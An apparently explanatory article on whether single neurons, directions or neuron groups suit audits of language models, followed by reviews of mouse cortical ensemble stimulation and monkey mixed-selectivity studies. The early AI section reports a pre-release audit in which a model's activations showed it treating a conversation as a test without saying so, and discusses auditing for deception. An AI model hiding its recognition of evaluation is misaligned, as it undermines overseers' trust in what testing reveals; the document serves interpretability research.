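# Whether groups of neurons, single neurons or directions are the right unit for auditing AI models

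## Neurons, directions and groups of neurons as units for an audit

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the predictions are good. Engineers do not design the steps the trained network uses to make a prediction, and they almost never know what those steps are. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work them out from the weights and the activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a text. One application is the audit, in which a developer or an outside examiner looks inside a model for computations that its written output may not reveal.

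An auditor has to decide what to track inside a model. The smallest candidate is the single neuron, one hidden unit of the network. Another is a direction, a fixed set of weights over many activations that gives a score for some supposed concept, such as "this request is harmful". A third is a group of neurons that contribute together to one function. Neuroscientists have long argued over a similar choice between single cells and ensembles (sets of brain cells that are repeatedly active together).

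Early work on artificial networks mostly studied single neurons. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) attribute the move away from single neurons to the discovery of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild the activations from a few of them. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata rejected the superposition explanation and argued that most neurons in current models are readable as they are.

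### What an audit tries to establish

The case for examining models' internals has grown stronger as models solve more problems without written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a pair of networks that translate activations into sentences and back, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. In some cases, the activations indicated that the model was treating the conversation as a test, though it never said so.

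Deception is the standard worry in auditing AI models. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) asks how a model would represent the true state of the world and the intention to deceive, and whether those representations are in particular parts of the network or spread throughout it. An auditor needs to know whether the model being audited contains a computation for deception, on which inputs it runs, and whether removing it changes the model's behaviour.

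A probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, can show that the activations contain the information needed to tell honest answers from dishonest ones. But probes pick up correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues warn, and a model may carry information that it never uses. To find out whether the model uses the information, the auditor has to intervene, for instance by ablation (switching a component off) or steering (adding a vector to the activations), and see whether the output changes.

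The choice of unit matters most when the auditor does not know what to look for. An auditor with a specific suspicion can collect labelled examples and train a probe. An auditor looking for a hidden goal of unknown content has no labels, and must break the network into parts, describe what each part does and check the descriptions. The choice of unit determines what those parts are.

### What a neuron reads and what it adds

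A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps a vector called the residual stream for each token position and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each position separately. Both blocks add their outputs to the residual stream, so its value after any layer is a running sum of the blocks' outputs so far.

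The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP block. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, write the block's output, leaving out constant terms, as

MLP(h) = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = σ(kᵢ · h).

Here h is the vector that enters the block, and kᵢ holds neuron i's input weights. The function σ is nonlinear. A simple choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron's activation, aᵢ, is a single number that varies from token to token, while its output vector, vᵢ, is fixed. With ReLU, if kᵢ · h is 3, the neuron adds three times vᵢ to the residual stream, and if it is −2, the neuron adds nothing.

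Most recent models, including the Llama and Qwen models in many of the experiments discussed later, use a gated version of the MLP layer. Each neuron has two sets of reading weights, each of which gives a dot product. One dot product passes through the nonlinearity and acts as a gate, and the activation is the gate multiplied by the other dot product. The activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and when it is negative, the neuron pushes the stream in the opposite direction to vᵢ. An auditor may therefore have to interpret such a neuron twice, once for each sign.

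The inputs that activate a neuron can look quite different from what the neuron adds to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. This neuron promotes the name John both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the same name in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Much of the evidence that neurons are unreadable comes from studying their inputs, which is one reason whether they are readable is an open question again.

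### Why neuron axes are special and residual-stream axes are not

A list of activations is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Any other set of axes could describe the same point, but the neuron axes are special because the nonlinearity σ acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have the values (1, −1) before the nonlinearity, ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates (√2, 0). ReLU leaves these unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result therefore depends on the axes in which the nonlinearity operates. Interpretability researchers call such axes a privileged basis.

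Nothing in the design of the residual stream gives its individual coordinates a meaning of their own. Blocks read from the stream and write to it through matrices, so an engineer could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix to compensate, and have a model that computes the same function with different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a model with 200 million parameters, after replacing its one axis-dependent normalisation step. The rotation changed the loss, the measure of prediction error, by far less than training with a different random seed does. A single coordinate of the residual stream, such as coordinate 700, is therefore a poor unit for an audit.

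Trained models depart somewhat from this picture. In a typical layer of the same model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 residual-stream coordinates took extreme values, which should not happen if all axes are alike. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it rescales the update to each weight separately. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, describes a difference between training algorithms that is consistent with this explanation. If one rotates the parameters, trains, and undoes the rotation, plain stochastic gradient descent arrives at the same model as it would have without the rotation, while Adam arrives at a different one. The special coordinates seem to be a by-product of training that the model doesn't need, since versions that Elhage and colleagues trained with random rotations between the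 stream and the blocks had no such outliers in the stream and predicted text just as well.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of components that accounts for subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. They needed about a hundredth as many components when they used neuron activations as when they used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, after the sum over neurons. They suspect that the privileged basis is the reason. Many earlier comparisons treated the output coordinates as "neurons", which made neurons look worse than they are.

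A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons during training, but does not guarantee it. Superposition is a hypothesis about why they might not align. How closely features align with neurons in real models is an empirical question.

### The three units defined

- A neuron is a layer number together with an index i. Its score on a token is aᵢ, and to remove it is to set aᵢ to zero, which takes the term aᵢvᵢ out of the sum.
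- A direction is a vector u in some activation space, such as the residual stream after a given layer or the neuron activations within one. Its score on an activation vector x is the projection u · x. If u has length 1, removing it means subtracting (u · x)u from x.
- A neuron group is a set of neurons, in one layer or several, with a rule that turns its members' activations into a score or a yes-or-no verdict. To remove the group is to set all its members to zero.

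The simplest rule for scoring a group of neurons is a weighted sum of their activations, which makes the group itself a direction. Each member in a layer has a fixed weight, every other neuron in the layer has weight zero, and the weights form a vector z. The group's score is z · a, a projection of the layer's activations a onto z. Shafran and colleagues likewise represent what a weighted group adds to the residual stream as one fixed vector, f = Σⱼ zⱼvⱼ. A single neuron is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero.

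A weighted group of neurons is a direction in the space of neuron activations, so the dispute cannot be about groups versus directions in general. The accounts differ on how many neurons take part, whether membership involves a threshold, and whether the group extends over several layers. Which space the direction is in can still matter, because neuron activations come after a nonlinearity, and a probe on the residual stream entering the block therefore cannot in general reproduce the group's score.

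A direction in neuron activations gives each neuron a weight, and it counts as a group of neurons only if most of those weights are zero or close to it. Shafran and colleagues enforce this by keeping the largest few percent of the weights in each feature and deleting the rest. But a small share of a model's neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in their loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold. The number matters more to an auditor who reads neurons one at a time.

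Suppose a layer has four neurons, the first three form a group, and a direction has weights (1, 1, 1, 0). The activations are (6, 0, 0, 0) on one input and (2, 2, 2, 0) on another. The weighted sum is 6 both times, so it doesn't distinguish one very active neuron from three moderately active ones. A threshold rule that requires at least two active members of the group would reject the first input and accept the second.

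Other weights would separate these two inputs, but if activations can be arbitrarily large, no choice of weights and cut-off reproduces the rule on all inputs. The score must stay below the cut-off however strongly one neuron in the group fires alone, so none of them can have a positive weight. It must also stay below the cut-off when none of them fire, so the cut-off cannot be negative. Then (2, 2, 2, 0) scores zero or less and does not exceed the cut-off, even though it satisfies the rule. If the network computes something like "at least two of these", a linear probe on the activations will sometimes flag an input where only one neuron fires strongly, or miss one where several fire weakly.

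It is harder to say whether networks do compute such things. Black, Sharkey and colleagues proposed describing a network by which neurons are on and which are off, ignoring how strongly they fire. When they grouped inputs to a small version of GPT-2 by these on-off patterns, inputs with similar meanings fell together. This does not clearly favor a threshold account, because most of the ordinary directions they extracted from the same model also had one coherent meaning each.

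Ablation results are just as ambiguous. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Removing any one of them does almost no damage, while removing several at once disrupts the prediction. This could mean that the prediction requires a minimum number of active neurons, or that the neurons' effects simply add up to more than the prediction requires. Counting active neurons also requires choosing what counts as active, because a gated neuron is seldom at exactly zero.

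The same six neurons are spread across layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, so a probe on the residual stream after layer 8 comes too early to detect the last three. After layer 14, all six contributions have been added into the residual stream, and a probe there may detect their total without showing where it came from. Joining the activations of the six layers into one vector of 86,016 entries would formally make a weighted group of neurons a direction in that space, but ordinary probes and steering vectors work on one layer at a time.

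### Tests for a unit

An audit is meant to support claims about what a model will do, so the first thing to test is a unit's causal effect. Arora and colleagues score a set of units in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives when they hold every other unit at its average value, and it should be near 1. Completeness is the share that survives when they hold the set itself at its average, and it should be near 0. Shilov and colleagues instead set neurons to zero and compare next-token predictions by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They call a group necessary if removing it changes the prediction, and sufficient if the prediction holds when they remove nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers. They also check that those layers matter, because any group would pass as sufficient in layers that don't affect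 the prediction. A sufficient group is still far from the whole mechanism, since the attention blocks and all the other layers keep running during the test.

Readability can be a matter of taste, so a useful test has to define it precisely. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways neurons might fail to be readable: they might have no identifiable role, no short description might cover what activates them, or the descriptions might be too loose to predict when and how strongly they fire. Prediction is the strictest of these standards, and auditors can also apply it to directions and groups. A label that fits the ten most striking examples but predicts nothing else is of little use to an auditor. The example of the John neuron suggests that auditors should also ask for a description of a unit's output.

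Coverage is the share of a model's behaviour that the units account for. An auditor who gets a clean result on one grammatical rule still knows little about the rest of the model, where a hidden goal may well be. Shilov and colleagues could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of their held-out test prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. For learned dictionaries, the corresponding gap in coverage is reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reproduce.

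Auditors want a unit's label to stay valid when the model is trained again. Neuron numbers don't correspond across separate training runs, because swapping two neurons together with all their weights leaves the network's function unchanged, but a neuron or group with the same job can recur. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, starts from an existing model and keeps the numbering, so an auditor can compare the two versions neuron by neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026) make this comparison in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* and conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. Learned directions are unstable in a further way, because they depend on the data used to train the dictionary as well as on the model. Sharkey and colleagues cite autoencoders that had no good entry for refusing harmful requests when trained on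 general text, but had one when trained on chats.

The units also differ in how much work it takes to find them. Neurons are already part of the model, and the attribution method that Arora and colleagues prefer ranks them all in a single backward pass, the computation that traces an output back through the network. The older method they compared it with took ten. A probe takes little computation to train once someone has labelled the examples. A sparse autoencoder needs a training run for each layer that the auditor wants to examine, and usually has more parameters than the layer itself. Groups need no training, but there are far too many to try one by one. The 14,336 neurons in a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B form about 103 million pairs, before counting larger groups.

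## Recalling an ensemble in mouse visual cortex by stimulating a few cells

The idea that a group of brain cells can be a unit in its own right long predates any method for testing it. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that cells that repeatedly fire together strengthen their connections and form what he called a cell assembly. Carrillo-Reid and Calderon (2022), in *Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior*, credit Rafael Lorente de Nó with an earlier version of the idea. If the connections inside an assembly are strong enough, exciting a few of its cells should excite the rest. Neuroscientists call this pattern completion, and it may explain how a small part of a memory can bring back the whole.

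Rafael Yuste of Columbia University has long argued that ensembles are the functional units of the cortex. Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019), from his laboratory, make this case in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*. Groups of cells in the visual cortex of mice fire together within windows of 200 to 500 milliseconds when the animal sees an image, and similar groups fire together when there is no image. The cortex therefore seems to store these groups and replay them. But cells can also fire together because they receive the same input, so recordings alone cannot show that the group does anything. Researchers have to intervene to find out, as they do with a probe on a language model.

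### Recording and stimulating chosen cells with light

*Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* (Papaioannou and Medini, 2022) reviews the method that made such interventions possible. Experimenters first give the neurons two genes, often by injecting a virus. One codes for a calcium indicator, a protein that fluoresces more brightly when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the cell fires. The other codes for an opsin, a light-sensitive protein, originally from microbes, that excites the cell when light of the right wavelength reaches it.

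A two-photon microscope records the fluorescence. Its infrared laser light scatters less in brain tissue than visible light does, and a molecule fluoresces only if it absorbs two photons almost at once, which rarely happens outside the focal point. The microscope can therefore pick out single cells below the surface. A second laser drives the opsin. Its light passes through a spatial light modulator, a programmable device that uses a computer-generated hologram to split the beam into many smaller ones, each focused on a different cell. The experimenter can watch several hundred cells respond to images and then stimulate any few of them in the same animal.

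The targeting is close to single-cell precision but doesn't always reach it. Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues built an instrument that can stimulate cells in several cortical areas (*Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, 2026). Its spots of light were 9 micrometres wide and 32 deep, but the zone in which a spot could excite a cell measured 23 to 38 micrometres across and 35 to 77 deep. In one test, 70% of the targeted cells responded. Stray light is a serious problem for pattern-completion studies because a neighbour that the laser excites by accident looks just like a cell that the network recruited. Calcium signals are also slow. Carrillo-Reid and Calderon point out that the behavioural experiments have worked with bursts of firing and ignored the timing of single spikes.

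### Imprinting a new ensemble

In *Imprinting and Recalling Cortical Ensembles* (2016), Carrillo-Reid, Yang and colleagues tried to create a new ensemble by repeatedly stimulating a group of cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision, in six awake mice. Only about 20% of these cells also belonged to ensembles that images evoked.

Before the training, stimulating a single cell had no consistent effect on the others. Afterwards, about 8% of the cells in the imprinted ensemble could each, when stimulated alone, recall a group of cells that had not previously fired together, with a recall rate of about 65%. The imprinted cells also began to fire together spontaneously. Both effects were still present the next day. Activity in the unstimulated cells did not rise, so the training had not simply made the whole area more excitable. The ensembles that responded to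 images did not change.

Carrillo-Reid and colleagues interpret the result as confirming Hebb's postulate. It shows that making cells fire together is enough to link their later activity, but it is weaker evidence for the mechanism Hebb proposed, because the experimenters measured activity and not the strength of synapses. *Intrinsic excitability mechanisms of neuronal ensemble formation* reproduced the stimulation in slices of mouse visual cortex and again found that the stimulated cells' spontaneous activity became more correlated. As its title suggests, the study looks for part of the explanation in how easily each cell fires, which can change without any new link between cells. The imprinted ensemble also had no known use to the mouse. In Discover's *Scientists 'Reprogram' Mouse Cortical Neurons With Light*, Carrillo-Reid and Yuste caution that they may not have imprinted an actual memory.

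### How to find the cells that recall a group

Since only a few members of an ensemble can recall it, the experimenter needs a way to find them. The 2019 study did this in two stages, the first of which identified the ensembles. The analysts turned the recording into a table of ones and zeros that marked each cell as active or silent in each frame of about 200 milliseconds. Each frame is then a vector with one entry per cell, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the activity was in those frames. The analysts then used singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into a few recurring patterns, to find clusters of similar frames. The cells active together in a cluster form an ensemble.

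The second stage fits a conditional random field, a type of probabilistic graphical model. Each cell is a node in a graph, one more node stands for the visual stimulus, and edges join nodes whose states depend on each other. In a simple pairwise form, the model gives a pattern of activity x = (x₁, …, x_N) the probability

P(x) = (1/Z) ∏ᵢ φᵢ(xᵢ) ∏₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ φᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here xᵢ is 1 if cell i is active and 0 if it is silent. The node potential φᵢ has one value for each of these states, the edge potential φᵢⱼ has one for each of the four joint states of two linked cells, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If φᵢⱼ(1, 1) is high compared with the other three values, the two cells tend to be active together.

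Each cell then gets two scores. Its node strength is the total strength of its edges. Its predictability is how well its activity predicts the ensemble's, measured as the area under a curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Cells that score higher than randomised models on both are the candidates for stimulation.

An edge in this graph is a statistical dependence, so two cells that share an input can have a strong edge without a synapse between them. A high score is therefore only a prediction that stimulating the cell will recruit others. In *Identifying properties of pattern completion neurons in a computational model*, Baker and Gong (2023) simulated 4,000 V1 cells, so they knew every connection and could check what makes a good candidate. They stimulated each of 30 pairs of cells from one ensemble 800 times. The best predictors of a pair's success were how many connections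 it had within the ensemble and how few steps separated it from the other members.

### Changing what a mouse does

The 2019 experiment tested whether recalling an ensemble changes behaviour. Thirsty mice learned to lick a spout for water when they saw a "Go" grating of drifting stripes, and to hold back when they saw a "No-Go" grating at right angles to it. Their score was the share of Go trials on which they licked minus the same share for No-Go trials. The Go ensemble had about 14 cells. It appeared on 88% of Go trials, always within half a second of the grating. Licking began later, after about 1.2 seconds.

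Carrillo-Reid and colleagues then manipulated the ensemble in three ways, each in six mice:

| What the mouse saw | Cells stimulated | Effect on the Go ensemble | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go grating at normal contrast | 6 to 13 random cells outside the ensemble | Appeared on 4% of trials | Fell from 81.5% to 66.8% |
| Gratings at low contrast | 2 pattern-completion cells | Appeared on 91.5% of Go trials, up from 46.7% | Rose from 58.3% to 82.6% |
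| Grey screen | 2 pattern-completion cells | Full recall on about 5% of trials | 70.8% after full recall, 18.3% after partial recall |

The experimenters conclude that ensembles can be both necessary and sufficient for a visually guided behaviour. The evidence for necessity is weaker. They excited other cells rather than silencing the ensemble, and the average number of active Go cells dropped from 6.3 to 1.3. The mice still scored 66.8% when the ensemble appeared on hardly any trials, so they could do most of the task without it, presumably using cells outside the microscope's view. An ablation result like this in a language model would suggest that a group of neurons contributes to a behaviour, but that the model has other ways of producing it.

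The low-contrast result is the most persuasive of the three. Stimulating members of the Go ensemble that the graphical model had not picked out left the ensemble's reliability at 47.5%, so the effect depended on which cells the laser hit, and stray light would not explain that. But about 10 of the 24 points of improvement came from fewer mistaken licks at the No-Go grating. Recall of an ensemble doesn't explain that part of the gain, because stimulating cells of the No-Go ensemble did not make that ensemble any more reliable.

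The grey-screen result is the most striking, since two cells seem to take the place of an image, but it compares trials by whether the ensemble was fully recalled. In Baker and Gong's simulation, stimulating pairs of cells also recalled their ensemble just under 5% of the time, and success depended on how close the ensemble's cells already were to firing. If a mouse's visual cortex is more excitable when the mouse is alert and ready to lick, full recall and licking would occur together even if neither caused the other. Stimulating five cells recalled the simulated ensembles reliably, so an experiment with that many cells could directly compare trials with and without stimulation.

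### Larger groups and illusory contours

Also in 2019, Marshel, Kim and colleagues reported a related result in *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, without looking for special cells. They chose cells by tuning, the kind of stimulus a cell responds to most strongly. Using a very sensitive opsin they had found in a marine microbe, they stimulated about 30 cells at a time, all preferring horizontal stripes or all preferring vertical ones. For comparison, they stimulated randomly chosen groups of the same size.

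In four mice untrained on the task, stimulating a tuned group activated other cells, which were more likely to share the group's preference than to have the opposite one. To guard against stray light, the analysis excluded every cell that the experimenters had ever stimulated and every cell close to one, which together made up 46% of the cells recorded. Mice that had learned to tell the two gratings apart also responded correctly when the experimenters stimulated the matching group with no grating on the screen. Activity did not spread widely when the experimenters stimulated fewer than a critical number of cells. Smaller groups in layer 5 of the cortex worked as well as larger ones in layer 2/3, which is nearer the surface.

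A mouse could respond correctly without seeing stripes, because mice can learn to report stimulation of the cortex itself. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* describes mice trained to do this with cells in the area that processes touch from the whiskers. Marshel and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that the activity that spread through the unstimulated cells resembled the activity that real gratings evoke, and that it predicted the animal's choice.

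Shin, Ogando and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*, tested pattern completion with illusory contours, edges that an observer perceives where the image has none. They made two images in which separate segments suggest a bar across an empty gap. They then swapped the lower halves to make two more images with the same segments but no illusory bar. A cell that responds to one of the first two images but to neither of the second two must be responding to the arrangement as a whole. About 4.3% of the cells in layer 2/3 of V1 responded this way. This selectivity for combinations resembles the mixed selectivity of cells in the prefrontal cortex.

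With no image on the screen, stimulating these contour cells recreated the activity pattern of the illusory bar in V1. Stimulating cells that respond to the individual segments produced the contour pattern in higher visual areas but not in V1. The contour cells appear to receive more input from those higher areas. Shin and colleagues conclude that higher areas infer the contour and send the inference back to V1, where the contour cells spread it to their neighbours. The experiment measured neural activity, so it doesn't show that the mice perceived a bar. It does show that the choice of cells matters, because stimulating the two groups had different effects.

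### Similarly tuned cells also suppress each other

Other stimulation experiments have found the opposite effect. Chettih and Harvey (2019) stimulated single cells in mouse V1 while the animals viewed gratings. The responses of nearby cells tended to fall, especially in cells with similar tuning. These cells seemed to compete to represent the same feature, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that similar cells bring one another into an ensemble.

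Ogando, Abdeladim and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations*, found that the effect of stimulating cells depends largely on how many are stimulated. They stimulated more than 1,000 groups of 1 to 100 similarly tuned cells in 15 mice looking at a grey screen. To measure the effect, they trained a linear classifier on responses to real gratings and applied it to cells outside the stimulated zone. Stimulating one or two cells made the classifier less likely to output the orientation those cells prefer, while stimulating 10 to 100 made it more likely to.

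Excitatory cells in V1 tend to connect to other excitatory cells with similar tuning. Ogando and colleagues found that excitatory cells also activate similarly tuned somatostatin cells, a type of inhibitory neuron. When the researchers stimulated about ten of these inhibitory cells, the excitatory cells with the same tuning became less active. A group of excitatory cells therefore both excites and inhibits similarly tuned cells, and the net effect depends on which pathway is stronger at the time.

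Even stimulating the larger groups did not complete a pattern in Hebb's sense. On average, nearby excitatory cells became less active at every group size. When the experimenters stimulated more than ten cells, the suppression fell mainly on cells that prefer the opposite orientation, so the remaining activity looked more like a response to the orientation that the stimulated cells prefer. A linear classifier scores activity along a direction, and the population's activity can move along that direction even if no more members of the ensemble start to fire. The classifier's output alone therefore cannot show whether the rest of the ensemble became active.

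These findings seem to conflict with the 2019 experiment in which stimulating two cells recalled a whole ensemble, but differences between the experiments could explain this. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues used trained mice, stimulated pairs that their graphical model had identified, and got reliable effects while a faint grating was already driving the ensemble. Ogando and colleagues chose cells by orientation alone, and the effects varied widely between groups of cells. If even the selected pairs recall their ensemble on only one grey-screen trial in twenty, an average over many small groups could easily hide the successes. The obvious test would be to stimulate both kinds of pair in the same animals, which no experiment here has done.

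Competition also occurs in the auditory cortex. Kang, Babola and Kanold (2025), in *Rapid rebalancing of co-tuned ensemble activity in the auditory cortex*, played tones to awake mice while stimulating five cells that responded strongly to a tone of 16 or 54 kilohertz. About 72% of the targeted cells responded more strongly than before. Other cells that preferred the same tone responded less to it, and cells that preferred the other tone were unaffected. Responses also decline when a sound repeats, so the experimenters ran a control with the laser at zero power. The drop in similarly tuned cells was larger with real stimulation. Total activity across the sound-responsive cells did not differ from the control. The change lasted into the next recording session, when the laser was off.

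Kang and colleagues suggest that the network keeps the total response to a tone roughly constant while each cell's share varies. If so, a weighted sum over all the cells tuned to a tone would describe the response better than a list of the few that fired. The disruption experiment in V1 also fits competition, since exciting a few unrelated cells silenced most of the Go ensemble.

### Whether ensembles are discrete and stable

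A cell either belongs to one of Hebb's assemblies or does not. Nobody has settled whether the ensembles in these recordings have such definite membership or are clusters that analysts draw in a population whose tuning and connections vary smoothly. Carrillo-Reid and Calderon acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition of an ensemble and that definitions depend on the technique used. Their review lists nine kinds of algorithm for analysing such recordings. The results also depend on the cut-off for counting a cell as active. If it is too high, little activity is left to group, and if it is too low, chance correlations make the ensembles hard to identify.

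The design of the tasks makes the question harder to answer, because two gratings at right angles will produce two clusters of recorded activity whether or not the underlying population has any gaps in it. In Baker and Gong's simulation, each excitatory cell had a preferred orientation anywhere between 0 and 180 degrees, and cells with closer preferences were more likely to be connected. This rule doesn't sort cells into separate groups, but a clustering algorithm still found 50 clusters, 49 of which had a preferred orientation. Cells in the same cluster were more densely connected and more correlated than random cells, much as one would expect of real ensembles. Baker and Gong set the number of clusters so that a typical one would contain about 40 cells, though their results held for a range of sizes.

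Supporters of discrete ensembles can cite two findings: the groups recur without any stimulus, and stimulating a few members can recall the others. Both would follow if an ensemble were an attractor, a pattern of activity that the network settles into once it gets close enough. But well-connected cells would also stand out in a smoothly varying population. A better test would be to show a mouse gratings at many intermediate angles. If ensembles are attractors, activity should jump from one pattern to the next as the angle changes, rather than shift gradually as it should in a continuous population. Auditors who cluster neurons in a language model also have to distinguish discrete groups from continuous variation, since a clustering algorithm will return groups from almost any data.

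The set of active cells in an ensemble varies even within one recording. On a typical Go trial, only 6 or 7 of the Go ensemble's 14 cells were active together. Kang and colleagues note that in the auditory cortex, repeats of the same tone activate different sets of cells, although the animal presumably hears the same tone each time. The imprinting experiment followed its ensembles only from one day to the next, and researchers disagree about whether membership lasts for weeks. If other cells gradually replace an ensemble's members, a list of members that predicts behaviour one month could fail to predict it the next, even if the population still represents the same thing.

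## Mixed selectivity in monkey prefrontal cortex

Most of the cells that experimenters stimulated in mouse visual cortex had a simple preference, such as for horizontal stripes. Cells in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports planning and working memory, are harder to label. A cell there may fire for one picture during one task and a different picture during another. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity because the cell responds to a combination of task variables. Stefano Fusi of Columbia University says in the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* that for decades neuroscientists discarded cells whose responses they could not understand. In 2013, he and other researchers argued that cells with mixed selectivity perform functions that cells with simple preferences cannot.

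### The memory task

That argument comes from *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013), which reanalysed recordings from two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two pictures one after the other and kept both in mind through a one-second delay. On recall trials, it had to look at the same two pictures in the right order. On recognition trials, it saw a second sequence and had to report whether it matched the first. Four pictures give 12 ordered pairs, so with two tasks there were 24 conditions. The researchers pooled 237 cells from many sessions and analysed them as if they had all been recorded at once.

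Many of the cells responded to a mixture of the first picture, the second picture and the task. Rigotti and colleagues removed the cells' average preference for one of these variables and could still decode that variable from the population. If cells have no average preference, a weighted sum of their responses has none either, so the remaining information must have been in how the cells responded to combinations of variables.

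### What a mixed cell adds

Let A and B be two task variables that are each 1 or 0, such as "the first picture was the flower" and "this is a recall trial". A cell's average response to the four combinations can always be written as

r = c + αA + βB + γAB.

If γ is zero and only one of α and β is nonzero, the cell has pure selectivity. If γ is zero and both α and β are nonzero, it has linear mixed selectivity, and its response to the two variables together is the sum of its responses to each. If γ is nonzero, the cell has nonlinear mixed selectivity, and its response to A depends on whether B is present.

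Suppose the animal must respond only when exactly one of A and B is true, a rule called exclusive-or. A linear readout adds up the cells' activity with fixed weights and responds if the total exceeds a threshold θ. With one cell for A and one for B, the weights must satisfy w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ, since either variable alone should trigger a response. The threshold cannot be negative, since the readout should not respond when both variables are 0. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the readout also responds when both are true. Adding cells with linear mixed selectivity would not help, because any weighted sum of their activity still has the form c + αA + βB.

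A third cell that fires only when A and B are both true solves the problem:

| A cell | B cell | AB cell | A + B − 2AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The readout is still linear, with weights 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of one half. The third cell supplies the nonlinear step. A single unit can easily compute that step. A ReLU neuron that receives A + B − 1 outputs AB, and a gated neuron in a transformer multiplies two readings together.

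The third cell is easy to misread when studied by itself. If all four combinations are equally common, the cell is active on half the trials with the flower and on none without it, and the same is true of recall trials. A researcher who tested one variable at a time would conclude that the cell has two unrelated preferences, and would call the same unit polysemantic if it were in a language model. Removing the cell would lose only the exclusive-or. A and B could still be read perfectly from the other two cells, so the third would look redundant in a check on either variable.

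Superposition can also produce units that seem to respond to unrelated features. Such a unit should respond to either feature alone, whereas the AB cell responds only when both are present. An auditor can therefore tell them apart by presenting each feature alone and then both together. Lists of a unit's most activating inputs are often not enough to distinguish them, because these lists rarely include such controlled comparisons.

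### Dimensionality and errors

There are 16 ways to assign a yes or a no to the four combinations of A and B. A linear readout of the A and B cells can produce 14 of them, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. Adding the AB cell lets it produce all 16. Rigotti and colleagues used the same kind of count to measure the dimensionality of prefrontal activity, the number of independent directions spanned by the average activity patterns for the different conditions. Noise makes this number hard to measure directly, because it makes every pattern look independent of the others. They therefore estimated N, the number of yes-or-no labellings of the conditions that a linear classifier could learn reliably, and took the dimensionality to be about log₂ N.

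With 24 conditions, the maximum dimensionality is 24, which corresponds to about 16.8 million labellings. If every cell only added up contributions from the task, the first picture and the second picture, the dimensionality would be at most 8: one for the baseline, one for the task and three for each picture. The dimensionality of the recorded activity was close to the maximum. Downstream cells could therefore learn almost any rule about the conditions by adjusting their weights, without any change in the prefrontal cells.

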